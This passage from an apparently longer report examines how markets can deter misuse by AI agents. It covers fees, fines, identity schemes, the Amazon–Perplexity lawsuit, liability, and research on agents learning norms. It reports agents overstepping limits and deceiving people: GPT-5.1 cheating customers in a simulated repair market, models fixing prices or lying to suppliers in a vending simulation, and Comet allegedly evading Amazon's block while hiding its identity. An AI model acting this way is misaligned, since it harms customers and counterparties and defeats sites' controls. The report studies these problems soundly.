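When effort no longer holds people back, a market can charge for each attempt, limit how many attempts each person gets, or penalise people who go too far. A fee of f per attempt joins the other terms in the condition for holding back:

g < e + f + pL + s

One advantage of a fee over a penalty is that nobody has to recognise the payer, so a fee works on strangers and on programs that feel no discomfort.

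If most attempts fail, g is the average gain per attempt, which can be tiny. Suppose a spammer makes $50 per sale and three in every 100,000 recipients buy. Each message then brings in 0.15 cents on average. With postage at 0.2 cents, a million messages would earn $1,500 and cost $2,000, so the spammer would stop. Someone sending one email to a landlord about a flat would also pay 0.2 cents, which is too little to notice.

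A fee can also reduce the number of requests without ending them. The buyer's agent in the earlier example asked 44 suppliers for a quote because each request cost 5 cents. If suppliers charged $1 per request, it would ask nine. The buyer's average best price would rise from $1,002 to $1,010, and the suppliers' total cost of quoting would fall from $440 to $90.

Fees do much less against moves that usually succeed. The ticket broker in the invented example made a $130 profit on each account, so only a fee above $130 per account, or $32.50 a ticket, would stop him. Fans would have to pay the fee too, so it would amount to raising the ticket price.

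### Postage for email

Engineers have discussed stamps for email since the 1970s. Levine (2026), in *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, still counts them among the "superficially appealing bad ideas" that won't go away. His reasons are much the same as in *Re: the e-postage argument* (Levine, 2004). The receiving system would have to confirm with the issuer that nobody had already used the stamp, so every email would need its own transaction. The credit-card networks, the largest transaction systems in the world in 2004, were far too small and too expensive for that. Thousands of internet providers would also have to settle accounts with each other. Spammers would hijack other people's computers, and the owners would refuse to pay the resulting bills.

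In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way to limit spam without charging money. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, which would take an ordinary user's machine a few idle seconds but limit how much a spammer could send. Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be.

1. A spammer needs about $2 a day from each machine to cover its costs and a modest wage. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message and might do so again, so the puzzle must keep each machine below 2,000 messages a day. That takes 43 seconds per message.
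2. The average machine sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, leaving out mailing lists. That is well under 2,000, but some machines solve puzzles four times as fast as others, and spammers would buy the fast ones.
3. Spammers can also steal computing time. If they control a million hijacked machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate mail means limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, or nearly six minutes per message. An average user's 60 messages would then take almost six hours of computing.

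Laurie and Clayton checked these limits against the records of a large British internet provider. When they measured hour by hour, the looser limit would have obstructed 5% of legitimate senders and the stricter one 13%. Their calculation depends on a response rate of 0.003%, which they pieced together from press reports. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues later wrote in *Spamalytics* that nobody had properly measured how often spam leads to a sale. But whatever the rate, a fee wouldn't deter spammers who use stolen machines, because the machines' owners would bear it.

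In 2006 AOL and Yahoo announced that senders could pay a company called Goodmail a quarter of a cent per message to get past their spam filters. The digital-rights group EFF (2006) objected that charities and hobby groups would struggle to pay, and that the two companies would have a reason to filter unpaid mail more harshly. Yahoo left in early 2010, and Goodmail closed after a buyer pulled out, according to Netimperative. Goodmail's failure is weak evidence about postage in general, since spammers could still send mail for free.

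### Canada's charge on market messages

Stock exchanges record every order and cancellation, which makes them a good place to measure the effect of a fee. Canada's market regulator recovers the cost of its surveillance from brokers and exchanges. Until April 2012 it billed them only for trades, but then it also began charging about 0.022 cents for every message, including new orders, changes and cancellations.

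Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared March with April for 248 companies in Canada's main share index. Messages fell by about 30%, and spreads widened by 9%. Most messages had come from 94 of the 3,516 trading accounts, which mainly supplied quotes for others to take. Spreads probably widened because the fee made these accounts update their quotes less often, which left more quotes stale.

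Large institutions paid wider spreads when they took other traders' quotes, but their returns on those trades, measured against the day's closing price, almost doubled. Small investors' spreads did not widen significantly, but they lost money on orders they had left waiting in the book, which other traders were now more likely to pick off. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) also found wider spreads, but found that prices moved less against institutions while they traded. *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2020) concludes that the change made small, uninformed trades more expensive and large, informed ones cheaper.

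The reaction is puzzlingly large, since one of the 94 heavy users sent about 250,000 messages a day on average, for which it would have owed only $55. Malinova and colleagues think that traders cut back partly because they couldn't predict the bill. The charge per trade also rose, from roughly 2.2 cents to 5.5, so the message fee wasn't the only change. The study had no unaffected Canadian shares for comparison, although a later study of a smaller Canadian exchange, covering 19 months, also found wider spreads.

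Such a fee would barely reduce a spoofer's profit. The hypothetical trader who made $10 from a round of false orders sent about ten messages, which would have cost her a fifth of a cent. Italy's tax, introduced in 2013, is more selective. It applies to orders that programs change or cancel within half a second, but only when these exceed a set share of a trader's orders, and it exempts market making.

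### Deposits and resold tables

A refundable deposit charges people only for bookings they don't use. If an agent books tables at five restaurants for eight o'clock on Saturday so that its user can choose at seven, and each restaurant takes a $20 deposit that it returns on arrival, the user loses four deposits, or $80. A diner who books one table and turns up gets the full deposit back.

The cancellation deadline matters more with agents than with people, because an agent doesn't forget to cancel. If the restaurants refund anyone who cancels by noon, the agent can hold all five tables until 11:59 and then release four.

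Deposits are less effective against resale, because whoever buys the booking turns up and the restaurant returns the deposit. The reseller forfeits deposits only on unsold tables. A reseller who books ten tables and sells four for $50 each makes $80 after forfeiting six $20 deposits, but would lose $40 if each deposit were $40.

New York instead regulates the resale sites. Mondaq's *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* explains that the state's law, in force since February 17, 2025, forbids websites and apps from listing a restaurant's tables without a written agreement with the restaurant, but doesn't forbid reselling a reservation. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and for reservation services it accrues daily for each restaurant, according to FindLaw's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations*. A site that listed 50 restaurants for a week could therefore owe up to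 $350,000. The state can detect a violation by looking at the site, without working out who made each booking. But the law doesn't address an agent that holds five tables for its own principal.

### When a fine becomes a price

Fees and fines can also weaken whatever restraint is left. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied them for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock. Their contracts didn't mention late parents, and when a parent was late, a teacher waited with the child.

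For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Six centres, chosen at random, then posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The centres added the fine to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking ticket cost 75. At the start of week 17, the centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the published counts.

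| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after its removal | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and didn't come back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, and the results fit both. Parents may have held back because they didn't know what the centre would do if they were often late, then taken the fine to mean that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In the condition for holding back, f rose by 10 shekels, but pL fell under the first explanation and s under the second. For many parents, the fall must have been larger than the fine. Removing the fine brought f back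 to zero but didn't restore pL or s.

Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, got the opposite result when it began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). Late pickups fell by 40%, from about 159 a month to 96. The fine was €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on family income, and the town could exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late. A working group that included parents had spent a year designing the scheme, and the town stressed to families that the staff had families too.

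This evidence is weaker than the Haifa experiment because the town had no comparison group and the researchers estimated the total from the only 11 centres with usable records for 2012. In those centres, late pickups for January to May fell from 271 to 157, although three centres saw an increase. The average delay hardly changed, from 14 minutes to 13. Because the town combined larger fines, the threat of exclusion and a consultation, nobody can separate their effects.

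Other results suggest that the amount of money and the existing level of trust both matter. Gneezy and Rustichini paid students to answer test questions, and those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. Deschamps and Pénin cite experiments by Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions reduced cooperation, notably where people had already trusted each other. Large charges usually deter, but a charge seems most likely to backfire when it is small, looks like the full price of the act and replaces a norm that was mostly working.

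Charging a fee risks displacing the sense of obligation that people in the market feel, though ordinary programs have none to displace. If suppliers charge everybody $1 per quote, a considerate buyer who used to ask three suppliers may feel entitled to ask nine. If the first few requests were free, most people would never have to pay the fee. The effect on language-model agents is less certain. An agent that had learned some consideration from human writing might treat a published fee as permission, much as the parents did.

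### Loopholes and unequal burdens

People can see from a written rule exactly how far they can go. The Haifa fine was the same for a parent 11 minutes late as for one an hour late, so it gave parents no reason to hurry after ten past four. The SOES day traders kept just outside the NASD's definition of professional trading. Searching for such gaps with software takes little effort. Suppose a site allows four free requests per account, and a new account costs 50 cents to open. An agent can make requests for 12.5 cents each by opening new accounts, so a higher fee per request will mostly lead agents to open more accounts.

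Fees also fall hardest on people whose honest attempts usually fail. If a job site charges $1 per application, somebody with a one-in-ten chance each time pays $10 on average to find work, while somebody with a one-in-200 chance pays $200, much as a spammer would. The site could refund applicants whom employers consider serious, but then the employers would have to read the applications. Asnières could scale its fines to income because it already used family income to set its charges, but a supplier who gets a request from an unknown agent doesn't know the principal's income.

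### What each tool needs to know

| Tool | Example | What it needs to know about the participant | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed allocation rule | Soft close, batch auction | Nothing (a ballot, though, needs one entry per person) | Software that the designer didn't foresee |
| Fee | Charge per message | That the payment is genuine | Making somebody else pay |
| Ration | Four tickets per buyer | Which accounts belong to the same person | Extra accounts |
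| Penalty | Laws on ticket limits and spoofing | Who acted, what they did, sometimes what they intended, and whether they can pay | Hiding, or having no money |

Changing the allocation rule is the best choice where possible, since it can remove the gain without anyone having to identify the agent. Penalties require the most information, and the ticket brokers' settlements of a few dollars per ticket suggest that penalties may deter little even when a court has all of it.

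Suppliers flooded with requests for quotes have no auction or queue to redesign, but they could charge $5 for each quote and deduct the fee from the price of an order. A buyer who asked three suppliers and ordered from one would pay a net $10 for the quotes, and the suppliers wouldn't need to know whether a person or a program had asked.

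## Identifying agents and deciding who answers for them

Fees work even when the market doesn't know who a buyer is, but a quota, a fine or a bad reputation works only if the market can tell that today's buyer is the one who caused trouble last week. Software makes it easy for that buyer to return under a new identity.

### Cheap names

Suppose a seller's agent makes $3 on an honest sale and $20 by taking a payment and sending nothing. If the market closes its account after a fraud, and the account would have brought in another 200 honest sales, the fraud costs the seller $600. But if the seller can open a new account for 50 cents, and buyers treat newcomers like everybody else, the fraud costs 50 cents. (These numbers, like the others in the examples below, are invented.)

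Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). A market can protect itself by treating newcomers worse until they have built a record. If new sellers had to charge $1 less on each of their first 25 sales, a new account would cost $25.50 and the fraud would no longer pay, but honest newcomers would lose the same $25.

A person with many agents can avoid penalties without abandoning an account. If a booking site bans any account that misses three reservations, a diner with one account can miss two without a ban, while a diner with 20 agents, each with its own account, can miss 40. Each of the 20 records looks like that of a slightly forgetful person. The agents can also leave each other good reviews. Computer scientists call this use of multiple identities a Sybil attack, and John Douceur argued in 2002 that a large network can almost never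 rule it out unless a trusted authority checks identities.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves and to stay off its site if it tells them to. The AI company Perplexity refused both demands. Their dispute led to the first federal appeals court decision on how American anti-hacking law applies to agents.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent, the Assistant. The appeal turned on how it works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains in detail:

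1. A shopper asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon. The browser, running on the shopper's own computer, fetches the page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as what to click.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Perplexity had also declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website. A separate string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out.

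Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was an intruder, even if its trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick" (MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025)).

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. She thought the question was close but reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, not just the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained through its agents, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The ban never took effect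 because the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended it a week later (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the shopper could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers. Another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent (Stockopedia).

The court ruled for Perplexity on August 4. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that this means a person. In their view, the shopper accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions didn't amount to entering Amazon's computers. Since the CFAA is also a criminal law, the judges resolved doubts in the defendant's favour, and they worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.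 The California claim failed for the same reason. Judge Milan Smith added in the opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon had relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social-media accounts in one place and caused messages to go out through Facebook. The judges replied that the earlier court had mostly examined whether Power Ventures had permission, and had assumed that the company was the one accessing Facebook.

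The court kept its ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A court could rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts the shop directly, or on a tool like Perplexity's earlier Buy with Pro, which allegedly placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed (Retail Insight Network).

A footnote also leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, which can matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray cite hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. hiQ won an important CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon's position may be weaker because its rules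 on agents address the customers who use them, not companies like Perplexity. Few shops want to sue their own customers. Amazon could still claim, for example, that Perplexity wrongly interfered with its contracts.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw). On September 10, the court refused to restore the ban. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on Perplexity's account of how Comet works, so a different account could change the result.

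### Who may keep an agent out?

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, saying that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

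Amazon argues that a company that buys from other businesses for customers should do so openly and let those businesses opt out, as food-delivery apps should with restaurants. Its security concerns are reasonable. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's computer. A shop that can't recognise an agent also can't easily tell a customer's assistant from a thief with the customer's password.

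But Amazon is also a competitor, with its own shopping assistants, Rufus and Buy For Me. Perplexity accused it of being "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal (2025)). An agent that skips the ads and looks for the cheapest kettle is useful to the shopper, and Amazon might dislike it for much the same reason. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the browser maker Mozilla joined, argued that letting site owners decide which tools people may use would harm competition.

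The law professor Eric Goldman thinks there is no easy answer. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), he writes that sites need the power to shut out hostile traffic but will claim more power than they need. He also cites the 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a maker of ticket-buying software. As he understands it, brokers operated the software themselves, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. A court that considered only who operated the software would hold the brokers alone responsible.

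Whether agents must identify themselves is a separate question from whether shops may refuse them, but agents have less reason to identify themselves if shops can then turn them away. Suppose an agent's maker earns $1 on a completed purchase. If the agent hides what it is, the shop catches it 30% of the time, and the maker loses the sale and spends 50 cents repairing the software. Hiding then earns the maker 0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $0.50, or 55 cents on average. If the shop turns away every agent that identifies itself, the maker earns nothing by disclosing. Disclosing earns more than hiding only if the shop lets through more than 55% of the purchases that declared agents attempt. A duty to disclose would therefore be much easier to enforce if large platforms could refuse agents for fraud, overload or poor security, but not for working for a rival.

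### Four ways to prove who is asking

Websites can't rely on the user-agent string, since any program can send any name it likes. Better methods exist, but they prove different things.

| Method | What it proves | Who runs it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Which company's agent sent the request | Agent makers and firms that filter web traffic | The site learns which agent a person uses |
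| Payment credentials | A cardholder allowed this agent to spend | Card networks and banks | The network can record more about what people buy and how |
| Agent identifiers | This agent acts for a traceable person or firm | Identity providers or registrars | Somebody holds a list connecting people to their agents |
| Proofs of personhood | Each account belongs to a different person | Governments or private issuers | Enrolment may require documents or body scans |

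Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began promoting a method of signing requests called Web Bot Auth in 2025. The agent's maker creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site receiving the request checks the signature against the published key. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so a copy of it won't work on another site or after it expires.

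OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Amazon's cloud division offered the same signing method to companies that build agents. But adoption is still voluntary and uneven. According to Amazon, Meta launched Muse in September 2026 without having it identify itself at all. Signing is also harder for an agent like Comet's that runs on the user's computer, because a determined user could extract a key stored there. And a signature doesn't identify the principal. If a ticket broker ran 75 accounts through the same company's agent, requests from all 75 would carry valid signatures.

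**Payment credentials.** Mastercard and Visa announced systems for agent purchases in 2025. Broadly, a cardholder registers an agent with the bank and confirms the registration, for instance with a fingerprint. The network then issues a token, a substitute card number that only that agent can use and that can have a spending limit. The shop can see at checkout that the agent has a real cardholder's permission, and a record shows what the cardholder approved if there is a dispute.

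These systems have the advantage that shops and banks already trust the card networks and have procedures for refunds. Visa had completed only hundreds of such purchases with its partners by December 2025, though it expected millions of customers to use agents within a year. A payment credential doesn't cover requests for quotes, free bookings or phone calls, where no money changes hands. It also doesn't limit anyone to one identity, since the brokers who evaded ticket limits had hundreds of cards.

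*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposes that each running copy of an AI system could carry an identifier linked to information such as who is responsible for it and whether it has caused incidents before. Two copies of the same model working for different people would have different identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, discusses tying an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company.

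Tobin South and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this with existing login systems, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*:

1. The user logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token confirming who the user is.
2. The agent has a token of its own, describing the software and its maker.
3. The user issues a third token that connects the first two and lists what the agent may do, for example "book one table for Saturday, deposit up to $20".
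4. The restaurant checks the tokens before accepting the booking.

The restaurant doesn't have to learn the diner's name. Identifiers can work like car number plates, which let a witness report a driver without knowing who they are. The risk is that whoever keeps the register can follow a person's agents everywhere, and a thief or a government could obtain the register.

Companies already give identities to agents on their own systems. Agreeing on identities that work across companies is harder. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents that share a set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. In August 2026 they still listed standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

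**Proofs of personhood.** A ballot needs to know that each entry comes from a different person, but not who the people are. Steven Adler and colleagues described how to do this in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer checks each applicant and gives nobody more than one credential. The credential contains a secret, from which the person's device calculates a code for each website:

code = F(secret, name of the site)

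F always gives the same code for the same person on the same site, so a second entry in the ballot would show up as a repeat. Codes for different sites look unrelated, and nobody can work out the secret from them. A zero-knowledge proof lets the device show that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. A site could therefore ban a person and all their agents without learning the person's name.

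The best-known private version is World, co-founded by Sam Altman, which scans people's irises. It had enrolled fewer than 20 million people by late 2025. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting iris data in 2024. EU countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which could make such checks more common, although the wallets weren't designed mainly to limit people to one account.

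People can also rent out their credentials. If an entry in a ticket ballot has a one-in-ten chance of winning four tickets, and a broker makes $140 on the four, the broker can pay a student up to $14 to use her credential. Requiring credentials is still better than allowing software accounts that cost almost nothing each, because the broker again needs a real person for every entry.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

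Identifying the principal helps only if the law then holds somebody responsible. In ordinary agency law, a person who appoints someone to act for them is bound by what that agent does with actual or apparent authority. For example, if a firm lets its buyer order goods for years and then privately tells him to stop, a supplier who hasn't heard can usually still hold the firm to the buyer's next order.

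An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because it isn't a person. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that it can't pay damages or appear in court. The firm still expects courts to draw on agency law, along with product liability, contracts and specific statutes. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, much as the Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant.

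For simple purchases, the two views give the same result. A uniform law that nearly all American states have adopted allows two programs to make a binding contract even if no person has read the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on the airline's website had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

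Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody asked for the misconduct. In the simulated repair market, GPT-5.1 cheated customers even when its instructions gave no objective. If a garage employee did that, the garage would usually have to compensate the customers, because employers answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If the law treats the agent only as a tool, a customer may first have to show that the garage was careless in choosing or supervising it. Holding the garage responsible as if it were the agent's employer would be fairer to the customer, who had no say in which agent it used. It would also avoid the problem in spoofing cases against learning programs, where the law requires an intent that perhaps no person had.

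The developer should share the cost when the fault lies in the model. A garage that receives three complaints a year might notice nothing odd, but the developer could see the same pattern at a thousand garages. Product liability won't always cover this kind of harm. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software sold from December 9, 2026, cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a customer's loss from overpaying for a gearbox.

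### What stockbrokers have to do

Stock markets faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Some brokers let clients' trading programs send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, banned this. A broker's controls must now check every order before it reaches the exchange and block any that exceed the client's credit limit, repeat an earlier order or look like mistakes. The broker can't leave these controls to the client, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

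On August 1, 2012, controls at the broker Knight Capital failed to stop old code on one of its servers from sending millions of orders to the market while trying to fill 212 small ones. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule.

The EU's rules, which took effect in 2018, require firms that trade with algorithms to test their programs before using them, watch them in real time, review them yearly and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange is responsible for making sure that those clients follow the rules. The exchange can see from each order's records which client placed it and which person or algorithm made the decision. Other traders can't see this information, so traders keep their privacy while the regulator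 can still identify a cheat.

A shopper can't be expected to test software or write an annual review, so for consumer agents the broker's role would fall to the company that provides the agent. It could work like this:

1. The provider checks the user's identity once and gives all of that user's agents the same code at any one shop.
2. Before an agent acts, the provider compares the action with set limits, such as two table bookings for the same evening or ten requests for quotes per purchase.
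3. A shop that has been cheated sends the code to the provider, which pays small claims itself and recovers the money from the user.
4. After repeated complaints, the provider suspends all of the user's agents together.

The diner with 20 agents would now lose all of them after the third missed booking. But if she spread them over ten providers, she could miss two bookings with each, or 20 in all, without losing any, unless the providers shared proof that she was one person.

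The comparison with brokers is weakest on market access. Only members can send orders to a stock exchange, so the SEC can reach every client's program by regulating a limited number of firms, whereas anybody can run an open-source agent at home and point it at a restaurant's website. Shops could accept only agents from approved providers, but approval would then be very valuable, and companies like Amazon, Google and Meta could most easily afford the checks and the compensation. Smaller providers might cope if their duties grew with the number of purchases their agents make, and if an insurer could cover compensation claims against them.

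## Training and policing agents to keep conventions

Markets would have less need to identify agents and sue their principals if the agents kept to conventions on their own. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield wants developers to build agents that recognise and follow a group's norms. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that a fixed document listing a model's principles isn't enough, because norms change and agents have to keep up.

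Li, Zhang and colleagues, including Hadfield, use the term "normative competence" in *NormGym* (2026) for the skill an agent needs to keep conventions. A competent agent notices when people punish someone, works out which act they are punishing and adjusts its own behaviour. Competence doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a swindler also needs to know what people expect.

### Should the agent hold five tables?

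Edelman and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out a norm by looking for behaviour in a group that its members' own desires don't explain. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) turns this into a calculation. Each agent starts with a guess about which rules nearly everyone follows, and updates it after seeing people obey or break them.

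Take an agent that could book five restaurant tables for Saturday and cancel four. It knows that only one of the last 20 diners held more than one table. (The numbers are invented.)

1. If there were no convention, the agent would expect 40% of diners to hold several tables for their own convenience. The chance of seeing exactly one in 20 would be about 0.05%.
2. If there were a convention that 5% of diners broke, the chance would be about 38%.
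3. The evidence is therefore roughly 770 times as likely if there is a convention. An agent that had thought a convention 10% likely would now be 99% sure of it.

Step 1 leaves out the tedium of contacting five restaurants. If tedium alone would stop all but 8% of diners, the chance of seeing one diner in 20 do it without any convention would be 33%, and the agent's confidence would rise only from 10% to 11%. The method can't easily distinguish diners who choose to hold back from those who are unable to do otherwise, which is a serious weakness when a convention used to be protected by the effort needed to break it. The agent would learn more from diners who have assistants to make the calls, or from how restaurants treat people they catch breaking the convention.

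The other approach, which psychologists call virtual bargaining, asks what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. Suppose choosing at the last minute is worth $5 to the diner and an empty table costs a restaurant $60. If the agent cancels two hours before dinner and half the tables stay empty, the four restaurants lose $120 between them, so they would never agree. If it cancels a week ahead and one table in 100 stays empty, they lose $2.40, and a deal is possible. The agent could therefore hold five tables for a few days but not until Saturday evening.

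A related test is to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. In a town with 500 tables and 300 parties, if each party booked five tables, the first 100 parties would take every table and the other 200 would have to wait for cancellations.

With virtual bargaining, an agent works out what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate. This suits actions that were tedious until software made them easy, because it doesn't rely on how people behaved before then. But the agent has to estimate other people's losses, and an agent trained to please its user may underestimate them.

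### How well models learn a hidden rule

Li and colleagues put a model into a simulated café, shop or other public place with several scripted agents. Each place had one of 50 hidden rules, such as which door to leave by or what shape of queue to form. The rules were arbitrary, so a model couldn't recall them from training. A red X appeared on anyone who broke the rule. The model had 200 steps to learn the rule, then had to run errands without breaking it.

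Claude Opus 5 completed its errands without breaking a rule in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was learning the rule rather than obeying it. People scored 88%, but that figure counts only the best human attempt at each rule.

The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from other agents' punishments and hardly at all from good behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but dropped it only after being penalised itself. An agent like this would have to offend somebody to learn each new convention. Real markets also give less feedback, since a restaurant may just stop accepting the agent's bookings.

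Training helped only a little. A small model that practised on some rules went from 0% to 13.7% on similar rules it hadn't seen.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that models can also learn too much. A small model joined a group of agents that would discuss exam questions only with members who followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Larger models edited the newcomer's messages to fit the rule. They also copied individual members' quirks, which nobody enforced, and kept doing so when a 200-word limit meant that quirks such as opening with a sonnet left less room for anything else. Young children copy pointless actions too, but less often when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

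GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a similar test in NormGym. It never mistook an unenforced quirk for the rule, though adding quirks lowered its score on two of the eight rules it had mastered. The clearer punishments in NormGym may explain part of the difference.

Both studies probably understate how well models handle conventions they have read about. But knowing a convention doesn't ensure that a model will keep it. In the vending simulation, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and still fixed prices.

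### Honesty and loyalty in a negotiation

Developers also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults, some of which users or developers can override. In a negotiation, it matters a great deal whether honesty towards the other side is a root-level rule or a default.

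Suppose the bicycle buyer from the earlier example sends an agent to bargain for her. The agent can keep her limit secret without deceiving anyone. A fixed rule against all false statements would forbid both the usual bluff about that limit and an invented rival quote, while a rule that users could switch off would allow both. To match what people accept, a developer would need a fixed rule against false claims about facts such as rival offers, and a looser rule for claims about the user's own limit.

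Edelman and colleagues criticise written principles more generally. Words like "helpful" and "honest" don't specify what to do when helping the user means misleading someone else, so a model may act differently each time. Detailed examples would help only with familiar cases.

A developer's published rules also don't reliably predict what its models do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers in the vending simulation, while its GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk.

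### Agents that report each other

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether agents could police each other. They simulated marketing agents competing for attention, chatbots competing for users and fishing fleets sharing a lake. Every agent received written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report rule-breakers. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent and ended its earnings.

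Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and they told others to win at all costs.

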